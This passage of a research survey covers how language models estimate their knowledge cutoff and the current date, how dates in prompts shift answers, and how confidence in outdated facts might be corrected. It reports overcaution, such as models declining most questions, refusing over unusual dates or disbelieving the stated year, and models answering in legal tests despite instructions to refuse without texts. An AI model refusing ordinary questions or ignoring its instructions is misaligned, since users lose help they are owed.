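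They then determined four dates for each model. Two are simply the developer's stated cutoff and the model's reply when someone asks for it. The date on which knowledge ends depends on a threshold halfway between chance and the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020:

threshold = 0.27 + ½ × (accuracy for 2015–2020 − 0.27).

A model that got 77% right for 2015–2020 would have a threshold of 52%. Its knowledge ends in the last quarter in which its two-quarter average accuracy stays above that threshold. Its claimed knowledge ends in the last quarter in which the share of facts it claims to know stays above half the 2015–2020 share.

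The table shows the results for the four main models, all older than the current generation. The claims come from the request to recall.

| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 54% | 50% | 43% |
| Facts it claims to know | 38% | 28% | 20% | 48% |
| Correct when it claims to know | 95% | 65% | 83% | 58% |
| Correct when it denies knowing | 61% | 48% | 34% | 29% |
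| Knowledge ends | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2021 |
| Claims end | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q2 2023 | Q1 2023 |
| Model's own answer | October 2024 | July 2024 | October 2023 | December 2023 |
| Developer's date | September 2024 | None given | October 2023 | December 2023 |

All four models keep claiming knowledge at least until the measured end of their knowledge. GPT-5 stops in the same quarter its knowledge ends, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 stop one quarter later, and Llama 3.3 stops seven quarters later. Two small Qwen models scored close to chance in every period but kept claiming knowledge until 2024.

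The sizes of the gaps are uncertain. GPT-4o's gap grows from one quarter to six quarters with lower thresholds. Llama's gap may also be specific to finance, since its last drop on Pęzik and colleagues' news questions came in September 2023, after its claims about financial facts had ended. Its claims may follow its general knowledge, which extends later than its memory for share prices and exchange rates.

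Within the period they know, three of the four models claim too little. The gap is larger than it looks for Llama and smaller for the others, because the correct answers include lucky guesses. If a model either knows a fact or guesses at random, the share k that it knows satisfies

k + 0.27 × (1 − k) = share of correct answers.

This gives about 67% for GPT-5, 37% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 32% for GPT-4o and 22% for Llama. GPT-5's rate of claimed knowledge is still far below its figure here, while Llama's is more than double its figure. The comparison is rough because the claims cover all 2,226 facts, while the correct answers cover only the 1,340 harder ones.

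The gaps between accuracy and claimed knowledge were widest for share prices. GPT-5 picked the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of prices. For instance, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the correct figure, $55.51, as a guess. Not claiming to know an exact figure is understandable, and the models' claims came much closer to their accuracy on interest-rate decisions.

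A model's denial that it knows a fact is therefore poor evidence that the fact lies beyond the cutoff. GPT-5 said it did not know any of the 231 harder facts from after its boundary, but it said the same of about 510 (46%) of the 1,109 from before it. Only about 31% of these denials therefore concerned facts from after the boundary, and GPT-5 picked the right answer for 75% of the earlier facts it denied knowing. Its claims to know a fact were much more useful, because it never claimed to know a harder fact from after its boundary.

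Newer models can be just as likely to decline to answer. Li and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra 1,800 questions about January to September 2026, a period that spans the model's measured knowledge boundary. When it had to choose an answer, it was right 53.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it was allowed to decline, it did so 96.4% of the time and got 98.4% of its remaining answers right. GPT-5.6 Terra declined 63.7% of the time, and only 52.2% of its answers were right.

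### Does declaring a date change what a model knows?

The dated prompt in Qian and colleagues' study changed how much the models claimed to know but hardly changed their accuracy. When GPT-5 was told to assume it was the month before, the share of outcomes it claimed to know already fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's share fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. GPT-4o responded in the same way. DeepSeek-V3.2's share rose from 37% to 46%, with almost no change in accuracy.

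The models were partly following the prompt. A model asked to answer as it would have on 31 December 2020 should not claim to know a share price from January 2021. But the $55.51 figure for Intel appeared again, this time as a prediction. A model's statement that an outcome is still unknown can therefore reflect the date in the prompt rather than what the model remembers. According to *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), prompts that impose an earlier cutoff are much less effective when the forbidden information is only causally related to the question.

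### What a wrong cutoff does to the sorting

If a model knows today's date, being wrong about its cutoff affects only whether it expects to remember the result of a scheduled event.

Unscheduled events are harder, because the model has to work out from its own memory whether anything happened. Suppose a minister had an even chance of resigning in a certain month, and let r be the chance that the model would have learned of the resignation from its training data. If the model remembers no resignation, the probability that there was one is

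(1 − r) / (2 − r).

Well before the cutoff, r might be 90%, and the probability falls to 9%. Near the cutoff, there is little text about the month, so r might be 20%, and the probability is still 44%.

A model that places its cutoff too late uses the 90% where it should use the 20%. It concludes that the minister almost certainly stayed in office, and treats a resignation it missed as something that has not happened. Llama 3.3 risks this error with financial events from mid-2021 to early 2023, a period it still claims to know about but mostly doesn't.

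A model that places its cutoff too early makes the opposite mistake. It allows for a 44% chance that it missed a resignation, even though having no record of one is good evidence that there was none.

Underestimating its cutoff becomes a more serious error if the model also assumes that the cutoff is today's date. gpt-oss-120b reports that its knowledge ends in September 2021, but its measured knowledge extends to September 2023. If its prompt includes the correct date, it might treat the World Cup of late 2022 as an event it missed and tell the user to look up the winner. If it assumes that it is still September 2021, it will treat the tournament as undecided and may offer a forecast, even though the winner is probably in its training data.

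## What date does a model think it is?

Whether gpt-oss-120b makes that mistake depends on N′, the present date it assumes. Asking the model what year it is may not reveal N′, because the model may copy the answer from its prompt while its grammar or choice of facts still fits another year.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Suze van Adrichem, Aditi Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University used two measures of the year a model assumes it is. In instruction-tuned models, both results are usually within a year of the end of the training data, but they differ when someone tries to change the assumed year.

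### Two ways to measure the assumed year

The first measure is the year a model states, which the researchers call the declarative current year. They gave instruction-tuned models ten requests, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and base models ten unfinished texts, such as "Today, the year is". They then averaged each model's most likely year across the ten prompts and rounded the result to a whole number.

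The second measure, the associative current year, comes from verb tense. After the words "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was" or "were". After "In 2040 there", it is more likely to continue with "is", "are" or "will". The researchers tried one year after another. The *tense-implied year* is the first one for which

P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will).

If a model favours the past tense after "In 2022 there" but not after "In 2023 there", its tense-implied year is 2023. Present and future forms count together because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "there is an election next year". For years between 1950 and 2050, the five verbs together received over 90% of the probability on average in every base model tested, so the measure misses little. The shift away from the past tense also appeared with 18 other wordings, including 12 in which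 the verb comes before the year.

In base models, the tense-implied year is a good estimate of the knowledge cutoff. Across 13 of them, it missed the cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues. It was right for four models, one or two years too early for eight, and one year too late for one. The 13 models have only five different cutoffs, so the sample is effectively smaller than 13. Adding a month to the prompt lowered the average error to 0.75 years, but it also put the present for one model, OLMo2-7B, in January 2029, five years after its cutoff.

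### Where in training the two years come from

OLMo 2 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. Researchers can therefore track how both years change during training. The models first learn to predict text from a large general collection of web pages, then from a smaller, more carefully selected one.

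When the training text changed, the tense-implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the version with 1 billion parameters (1B) and from 2022 to 2024 in the one with 7 billion (7B). It stayed fairly stable within each stage and during later instruction training. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted how often each year appeared with each tense in samples of the training text. Counts of the exact phrase "In [year] there" implied 2020 for the first collection of text and 2024 for the second. A looser count, of years and verbs anywhere in the same sentence, implied 2017 and 2023. The models seem to have picked up the tense that writers used for each year.

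The model's stated year becomes consistent much later. At the end of the second stage, the 1B model's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the model assigned them an average probability of only 6%. The model then went through supervised fine-tuning, the first step of instruction training, in which a model learns from example requests and replies. Afterward, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60%.

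Fine-tuning might have had this effect because it taught the model to answer the question, or because the examples mentioned 2023 so often. To separate the two explanations, the researchers fine-tuned the 1B model again on altered data. In one run they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples. The resulting model consistently answered 2021, while a control model fine-tuned on the unaltered examples answered 2023. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers consistent, but the years in the examples affected which year the model gave.

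Eight more runs used examples with a constant added to the four-digit numbers. Adding 200, for instance, turned 2023 into 2223. In every run, the year the model stated was within a year of the target. The year implied by its tense matched the target only for 2029, and came within three years for 2017 and 2041. The model with the 200-year shift gave the year as 2223, but its tense still switched at 2022.

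### Does a date in the prompt move both years?

Developers usually tell a model the date in its system prompt instead of retraining it. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by completing the sentence "The current year is" with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 1B model stated the correct year in 50.7% of cases, with an average error of 6.82 years. Another copy, fine-tuned with "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt, stated the correct year in 94.6% of cases, with an average error of 0.45 years. It had learned to use whatever year was in the sentence, although it had only seen 2023 there.

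The tense-implied year hardly responded to the prompt. It matched the target for five of 351 years (1.4%) with the first model and six (1.7%) with the second. It always fell between 2019 and 2030, so even those matches may have had little to do with the prompt.

Larger and newer models gave mixed results. The table shows how often each year exactly matched the one in the prompt.

| Model | Stated year matches | Tense-implied year matches |
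|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The largest Qwen model's verb tense matched the prompt's year in 53.3% of cases, far more often than the small OLMo model's. This suggests that the year implied by tense is not fixed in every model, although size alone does not explain the difference. The stated year can also be hard to change, as the 29.6% for the largest Gemma model shows. Exact matching is a strict test, because a model whose tense followed the prompt but always switched a year late would score zero.

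### What happens inside the model

The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that produce each answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers. They ran the 7B model on pairs of prompts such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there", and copied one component, a particular combination of those numbers, from the 2040 run into the 1960 run. If that component determines the tense, the model should continue the 1960 prompt as if 1960 were in the future.

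Copying one component at the last token of the year was enough to produce the expected tense in layers 4 to 22. A randomly chosen component did so in only 14% of cases, the share of pairs where both years required the same tense anyway. Copying from a phrase without a year, such as "In Amsterdam there", usually failed. But copying from a number in a sum, such as 1789, worked more than 90% of the time in some early layers, so the model seems to process any four-digit number as a possible year at first. Van Adrichem and colleagues compare getting the tense from the year to recalling a fact, such as the capital of a country.

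In a second kind of experiment, the researchers switched off part of the network for one token across five consecutive layers and measured how much the answer changed. For verb tense, the year itself mattered most in the early layers and the final token mattered most in the later ones. For the stated year, the most important token was often the first one in the prompt, even if it had nothing to do with time. The other important places differed between wordings such as "What is the current year?" and "Current year:", and they found no mechanism that all the wordings shared.

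Editing the parameters directly also moved only the stated year or the tense-implied year, not both. The researchers edited the 1B model towards eight target years between 1988 and 2223. When they targeted the stated year, it matched the target every time, but the tense-implied year stayed between 2020 and 2023. When they targeted tense, the tense-implied year came within six years of the target every time, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

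### What a verb tense does not prove

The test measures one word after a short fragment, and a model can predict that word from the way people write about each year. A tense-implied year of 2022 is therefore not enough to conclude that a model believes it is 2022 and reasons accordingly. Similarly, people who write last year's date on a form in January usually know what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether models with the wrong tense also miscalculate someone's age or treat past events as future ones.

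Another of their tests gives good reason to be cautious about inferring a model's assumed date from verb tense. They replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", and checked the tense of the next verb. The OLMo 2 models have a cutoff in December 2023, but the past tense was more likely for all 29 events, including the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics. If tense revealed the assumed date, these models would place the present after the 2028 Olympics when the prompt names an event, and around 2023 when it names a year. A more likely explanation is that "During the..." favors the past tense because people mostly use it to describe events that are over.

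Asking models for recent facts does not reveal a clear date either. The researchers asked for the most recent example of 18 recurring things, such as the host of the Summer Olympics or the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of prompts, an older answer for 81% and an invalid one for 15%. Their instruction-tuned versions declined to answer 54% of the time.

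People normally take "December" to mean the most recent one, but a model may not connect an incomplete date to the present. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives examples from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025. GPT-4.1 answered yes to the question in the title, and yes again when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December.

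N′ may therefore differ between tasks. A developer who wants to know whether a model treats the World Cup final as over should ask it about the final as well as today's date.

### Set the Clock: whose answers are they?

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) measured the date a model assumes by the facts it gives. The study turned Wikipedia tables into 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. It asked the questions without mentioning a date, then scored each reply against the correct answer for every year.

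Meta's LLaMa2 had a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019. Researchers described this as temporal chaos, in which a model learns answers from many periods without learning which one to use.

The researchers tried three ways to bring LLaMa2 up to date. First, they added "as of year" and a target year to the question, along with five example questions and answers. Second, they fine-tuned the model on the target year's answers without mentioning any date. They used 5,000 questions that the model could already answer correctly in at least some of its ten attempts, to change which knowledge it used rather than teach it new facts. Third, they searched back year by year from 2022 until they found an answer the model could already give, then trained it to name that year before answering.

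All three methods helped, and fine-tuning to a target year worked better than prompting. The best result for 2022 was 62% above the original model's score on that year's answers. Fine-tuning to 2010 raised the score on 2010 answers to as much as 2.8 times the original. LLaMa2 had therefore stored many answers, old and new, that it did not give by default.

Zhao and colleagues describe their method as adjusting a model's internal sense of time. This claim goes beyond their evidence, because they measured only which year the model's answers matched. The later OLMo experiments show that one apparent sense of time can change while another does not. A model fine-tuned to give answers from 2022 could still state a different year, or phrase its sentences as if the year were 2019.

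### Does the date in a system prompt affect other answers?

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether the date in a system prompt affects tasks that have nothing to do with time. Both changed only the date.

In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming. They ran each model on the same 96 items per task under each of nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Repeating a run with the same date reproduced every answer exactly, so any change in the answers came from changing the date.

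Changing the date flipped a median of 6.6% of items between right and wrong, and up to 23.7% for one combination. Moving the date by a single day flipped 4.3%, about the same as changing how many prompts the computer processes at once, which flipped 4.2%. Date changes affected overall scores much less, by a median of 2.3 percentage points, because gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested every date in 2024 on nine models and six datasets. The table shows the differences in score between the best and worst dates.

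| Task | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Mathematics | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Programming | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

These gaps compare the two most extreme days of a year, so two ordinary days will usually differ by less. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over one week in December 2025 and found differences of up to 4% on one set of difficult science questions.

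No date consistently gave higher accuracy than another. For multiple-choice questions, the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. Two models were on the same side of their yearly averages on 51% of dates, about what chance would produce. Rewording the system prompt in six ways caused as much variation in one model's accuracy as changing the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore treat the date as noise. The scores are not evidence that models recall less, or act as if they were further from their cutoff, with later dates.

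Some dates far from the present have a much larger effect on Meta's Llama models, whose system prompts state a cutoff of December 2023 just above the date. Zahran and colleagues searched all possible dates for ones that hurt performance. A date in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on general-knowledge questions by 36.5 points. The models often refused to answer and questioned the date. When the date was in 1963, refusals accounted for 61% of the correct answers that the smaller Llama 3.2 3B lost.

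The models reacted partly to particular strings of text and not only to the order of the two dates. When the researchers changed the stated cutoff so that 1941 and 1963 came after it, most of the loss disappeared. But a cutoff in the year 3000 also removed 40–61% of the loss, although both dates were still earlier than the cutoff. For Llama 3.1 8B, no year from 1 to 9999 lowered general knowledge or mathematics scores by more than 5.2 points when the day was fixed at 14 July. None of the dates tested between 2024 and 2026 caused a statistically significant loss.

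Supplying the date is still worthwhile, but anyone comparing models should use the same date for all of them and report it.

### How to estimate the date from the cutoff

A model without a date in its prompt can still do better than assuming that it is the day of its cutoff. It can add the usual delay before release and part of the time that people will use it:

average present date = K + d + L/2,

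where d is the time from cutoff to release and L is how long the model stays in use. The formula assumes that people use the model equally often throughout that time, so the average question comes halfway through.

The delay between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release varies. The dates listed by Pęzik and colleagues imply about four months for Claude Sonnet 4 and seven for Claude 3 Opus. Those in *LLM knowledge cutoff dates* (2026) imply about five months for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, a year for Kimi K2.6 and sixteen months for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The gap can be as short as two months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the Korean page for that model's system prompt, has a prompt dated 1 September that gives the end of June as the cutoff.

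If a model's training data ends in late January 2026, and people start using it five months later (d) and stop after a year (L), it will be in use from about 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027. The best single guess for the current date is then around 1 January 2027. If someone asks the model a question in early December 2026, that guess is only about a month too late.

The range is more useful than the single guess because it gives the probability that a scheduled event has happened. The World Cup final of 19 July comes 18 days into that year, so the chance that someone is asking on or after that day is 347/365, or 95%. For control of the House, known by 4 November, the chance is 239/365, or 65%. For the 2028 presidential election, it is zero. At the 10% threshold from the coin example, the model should search for the first two results but not the third.

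These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If most people move to a newer model after a few months, more of the questions come early, and the chance that the midterms are over falls. If the delay before release is sixteen months, as for Gemini 3.5 Flash, both the final and the midterms are over before anyone can use the model. A clue in the conversation, such as an unfamiliar product, should also move the estimated date later.

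A model that places its cutoff too early can estimate a current date that is before its own release. Claude Sonnet 4 places its cutoff in April 2024, nine months too early. Adding eleven months to that date gives March 2025, two months before the model's release, whereas starting from the correct cutoff gives December 2025. Since models tend to place their cutoff too early, they should probably lean towards a later estimate of the current date.

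In Opper's *What year is it today?*, an informal trial from May 2026, six models answered the question in the title and then saw each other's replies. GPT-5.5 read the correct date, 15 May 2026, from its context. Ministral 3 8B first answered 2024, then changed to 2026 after reading GPT-5.5's reply. GLM 5.1 answered 2024 because it placed its cutoff in that year, which is the error N′ = K. Gemini 3.1 Pro also answered 2024, but attributed the year to its system environment. Kimi K2.6 declined to give a year.

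Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to estimating the date. It reasoned that its knowledge extended into 2025 and that developers typically deploy models for a year or more after their cutoff, but it answered 2025 even though those premises pointed to 2026. It also placed its cutoff too early, since the actual cutoff was January 2026. The trial used only one question, and the models did not all have the same information, so it can't show how often each would make these mistakes.

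Models can also use a date without being certain that it is right. In *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, the blogger sphelps asked several models in May 2026 what they could infer about the world after their cutoff. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both found the date 9 May 2026 in their instructions. Claude had only medium to high confidence that this was the real date, because someone could have put a made-up date in a test. Some doubt is reasonable, but in ordinary use a model should expect a stated date a few months after its cutoff. Gemini 3 took such doubt too far in November 2025, when it refused to believe that it was 2025.

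## Why do models give outdated answers with confidence, and can the confidence be corrected?

Even a model that has the correct current date can give an outdated answer. If a question is about the World Cup final, the model can compare the event's date with its cutoff, but a question such as "Who runs this company?" names no event. If the model learned in January that a woman was chief executive, it can answer with her name, and nothing in the question suggests that she may have left in May.

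The model's confidence may have been reasonable at its cutoff. If it named companies' chief executives correctly 95% of the time in January, a confidence of 95% was well calibrated then. By December some of those companies have a new chief executive, but the model still gives the old names with 95% confidence.

### Did the model miss the change, or ignore it?

A model can give an outdated answer even when it knows about the change. At least 20 of the 67 models tested in *ViAdminShift* knew about Vietnam's 2025 reform, which cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34. When asked a plain question about an old address, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised that share to as much as 100%.

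The placement of the date mattered. In a small follow-up with 80 addresses, 12 models had today's date in their system prompt and answered without reasoning first. Ten of them still gave only the old province 68–100% of the time. When eight models could reason first and the question itself began with an "as of" date, seven never gave only the old province. Lowering such a model's confidence would be the wrong remedy, because it can already produce the right answer.

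Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six small models who led, coached or owned various organisations. For positions that had changed hands since the model's cutoff, they counted 850 wrong answers that named a former holder. In 454 of these (53%), that person had already left before the cutoff.

The evidence from medicine is weaker. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions on which a later review had changed the verdict. The models gave the outdated verdict 32–41% of the time, but there were only three possible verdicts, so random guessing would produce the outdated one a third of the time. The paper's search of one model's training data is more informative. The search found more mentions of older reviews than of recent ones.

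### Early measurements of the loss

In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) had annotators examine questions from a widely used collection of search queries, and about one in six had answers that depend on when or where someone asks. They then gave question-answering systems an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia, but the systems were still about 15 percentage points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed since their training data was collected than on those whose answers had not.

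In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tried putting the year in front of each piece of training text. They trained models on news from 2010 to 2018 and tested them with incomplete sentences such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for". The score measured how many words an answer shared with the correct one. Without years in the training text, the score fell from 28.1 for 2010–18 to 19.8 for 2019–20. With years, it fell almost as much, from 29.6 to 22.2. None of the models predicted the facts that changed after 2018. The model trained with years was better only at keeping the facts that had stayed the same.

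Its confidence also fell at a more sensible pace as the year in the question moved from 2019 towards 2029, dropping faster for facts that had changed before. On 86 handwritten questions, the model was more uncertain about things that change often, such as the city hosting a yearly sports event, than about the location of a landmark. The set is small and reflects its writers' choices, but the results suggest that a model can learn which kinds of facts go out of date quickly.

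### Predicting how long a fact will last

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a separate, small language model to predict how long a statement stays true. For example, "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" stays true for four years. The training examples came from dated facts in Wikidata, a public database, and from news phrases such as "a new 12 month contract".

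One version of the predictor spreads its probability over 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. The correction is then

adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(duration ≥ time since training).

If the predictor gives a 30% chance that a fact lasts less than three years, a confidence of 95% falls to 66.5% after three years. Another version predicts a single duration and sets the confidence to zero once that much time has passed.

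Zhang and Choi tested the correction on 322 questions from SituatedQA, using two systems with knowledge from 2018. T5 answers from memory, and DPR searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. By 2021, the answers to 157 of the questions had changed. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between the systems' confidence and their accuracy.

| | T5 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by the 2018 answers | 36.0% | 37.9% |
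| Correct by the 2021 answers | 17.4% | 17.1% |
| Calibration error in 2018 | 13 | 22 |
| Calibration error in 2021, uncorrected | 26.5 | 43.3 |
| After lowering every confidence equally | 18.0 | 25.9 |
| With a single predicted duration | 18.5 | 26.8 |
| With probabilities for 13 durations | 13.1 | 23.5 |
| With confidence zero for every changed fact | 11.6 | 17.2 |

The full correction cut the error by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR. Lowering every confidence score by the same amount accounts for most of that improvement, about 63% for T5 and 88% for DPR.

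The correction was less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The chance that a correct answer from T5 got a higher confidence than a wrong one was 76.6% before the correction and 76.5% after it. For DPR, the chance rose from 62.9% to 65.4%. Another test kept only answers above a confidence level that had given 55% accuracy in 2018. In 2021, the correction raised DPR's accuracy above that level from 22.4% to 43.5%, but T5's only from 27.2% to 29.3%.

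Giving DPR a 2021 copy of Wikipedia raised its accuracy from 17.1% to 19.6% but left its calibration error at 37.0. The predictor could also be used to limit searches, with DPR searching the new Wikipedia only if T5's answer was at least 50% likely to have changed. This combined system searched for fewer than half the questions and reached 20.5% accuracy, about three more correct answers than when DPR searched every time.

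Zhang and Choi list several limits. They tested only one three-year gap on a small set of questions, and facts can change much sooner than expected. How long a type of fact usually lasts can also change, as with the world's tallest building. Their formula also ignores when a fact became true. In 2018, the last volcanic eruption in Iceland had been in 2010, and the predictor gave that answer a duration of ten years. Counting from 2018, the answer still counted as current in 2021, but ten years had already passed since 2010, and a new eruption began that March.

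Zhang and Choi also compared their method with GPT-4, whose prompt gave a cutoff of September 2021 and the date 12 May 2023. GPT-4 mentioned its cutoff or its lack of current information for 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, and for 79% of those whose answers had not, so the warning gives users little help in deciding which answers to check. Zhang and Choi counted all these replies as abstentions, even those that gave an answer with a caveat.

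### How fast should confidence fall?

A simpler formula shows the size of the effect. Suppose facts of a certain kind last L years on average and are equally likely to change at any moment. After t years, a share e^(−t/L) of them is still true, so

adjusted confidence = original confidence × e^(−t/L).

For facts that last five years on average, 82% are still true after one year and 55% after three. A confidence of 95% at the cutoff therefore becomes 78% after one year and 52% after three. The table adds two other kinds of facts.

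| Average duration | At the cutoff | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 35% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 years | 95% | 78% | 52% | 35% |
| 50 years | 95% | 93% | 89% | 86% |

Zhang and Choi's predictor estimates a separate set of probabilities for each fact, and these need not follow a constant rate. The simple formula assumes a constant rate, so it needs only an average and ignores how long a fact has already been true. This assumption fits fixed terms poorly. Suppose a president had served three years of a four-year term at the cutoff, and someone asks two years later who is president. If Zhang and Choi's predictor gives a 100% probability that the fact lasts four years, their formula leaves the confidence at 95%, because only two years have passed since training. The constant-rate formula gives 58%. A model that can use the election calendar can do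 better than both by working out that the term has ended.

Both formulas depend on the time since the cutoff, t = N − K, so they require the present date. For a model with a cutoff in late January 2026, t is ten months by early December, and its confidence in a fact that lasts five years on average should have fallen from 95% to 80%. If the model uses January as the present date, t is zero and its confidence stays at 95%. If it uses the correct date but places its cutoff in late August, t is only three months and its confidence falls to 90%.

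This can change whether a model searches. With the payoffs from the coin example and a search that is certain to find the answer, searching gains 15 on average at 80% confidence and nothing at 95%. The model that mistakes its cutoff for the present would therefore have no reason to search.

Adding the date to a prompt is not enough to make a model apply such a formula, and it can affect calibration in unrelated ways. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that calibration error differed by up to 6.15 percentage points between the best and worst dates of 2024.

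### Can a model tell which facts change quickly?

Models are fairly good at judging whether an answer will change over time when asked directly. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on this, using questions from a chat assistant's users. The best model scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.64, but two scored below random.

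The models' uncertainty about their answers was much less closely related to whether an answer can change, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.35 on 400 questions. Correlations this weak are of little use for deciding which answers to check. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) had also found that confidence differs between changeable and permanent facts.

Estimating how soon an answer will change is harder. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into 12 classes, from "within an hour" to "never". Given no examples, six models chose the right class 29–40% of the time and came within one class 60–76% of the time. An error of one class can matter a great deal. If a model estimates that a fact will last one year when it lasts five, the formula gives a confidence of 35% after a year instead of 78%.

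For 28% of the questions, the rate also depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games and then stays the same for years, so a constant rate is wrong in both periods. These figures are approximate because a language model assigned the classes, and human annotators agreed with it on about three quarters of a sample.

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether such signals can identify facts that changed after a model's cutoff. Using 3,511 questions, they checked how often a changed fact got a higher score than an unchanged one, where 50% is chance. Measures of confidence and consistency scored 49–56%. A model can give a former coach's name every time it is asked, so asking it several times doesn't help.

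A constant-rate formula like the one above, with each fact's rate based on its changes before the cutoff, reached 71%. It works only for facts with a recorded change, so 8% of the questions were excluded. On the remaining 92%, a small program that read the models' internal numbers reached 91%. The researchers had trained it on examples of facts that had and had not changed.

In a simulation that allowed checking only a fifth of the answers, this program found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the constant-rate formula and 45% for a common measure of uncertainty. The result is promising, but the program probably detects signs that a change was likely, rather than information about the change itself. Some models' training data may also include changes from after the cutoffs the researchers assumed. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, which users of most commercial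 chatbots don't have.

### Outdated answer keys

Testing any such correction requires current answers, but many popular benchmarks have old ones. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the stored answers to time-sensitive questions in five of them with what a search program found online in July 2025. In four of the five, 24–37% of these answers appeared to be out of date. One benchmark still listed China as the most populous country, so a model would lose a point for answering India, and a model that was 95% sure of China would look well calibrated.

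The figure for the fifth test, BoolQ, was 64%, which is hard to believe because BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, and random guesses would disagree with the stored answers only about half the time. Errors in the search or in comparing answers probably explain part of the high figure, since human checks found the search program about 90% accurate.

Across the five tests, eight models gave up-to-date answers to 8–24% of the time-sensitive questions but were marked wrong because the answer key was old. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave more outdated answers when it was shown the old passages that BoolQ supplies with its questions. Without the passages, its answers matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the old key. With them, its answers matched the old key 12.2 points more often.

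### When the law changes after the cutoff

German statutes allow a cleaner test because each version took effect on an exact date. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, used a language model to write legal cases whose outcome depends on a recent amendment, and legal experts removed the faulty ones. In one case, a tenant uses email in February 2025 to object to an eviction. An email has been enough since 1 January 2025, but before that the law required a signed letter.

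The researchers tested two models with cutoffs before November 2024 on 115 such cases. The table shows how often each model got the outcome fully right and how often it applied the right version of the law. A third model graded the answers, and its grades agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample.

| | ChatGPT-5.1: outcome | ChatGPT-5.1: version | Claude Sonnet 3.7: outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7: version |
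|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Dated statutes, by text similarity | 83% | 75% | 87% | 70% |
| Dated statutes, by table of contents | 83% | 73% | 83% | 71% |

Without documents, neither model gave fully correct legal reasoning in any case. Many of the cases had a yes or no answer, so some correct outcomes were probably luck. The researchers instructed the models to rely only on legal texts supplied to them and to refuse if the information was insufficient. In this setting the models had no texts, yet ChatGPT-5.1 never refused and Claude refused only 22 times. Each case also contained a date after the cutoff, which should have been a warning that the law might have changed. The researchers did not ask for probabilities, so "confident" here means answering without signalling doubt.

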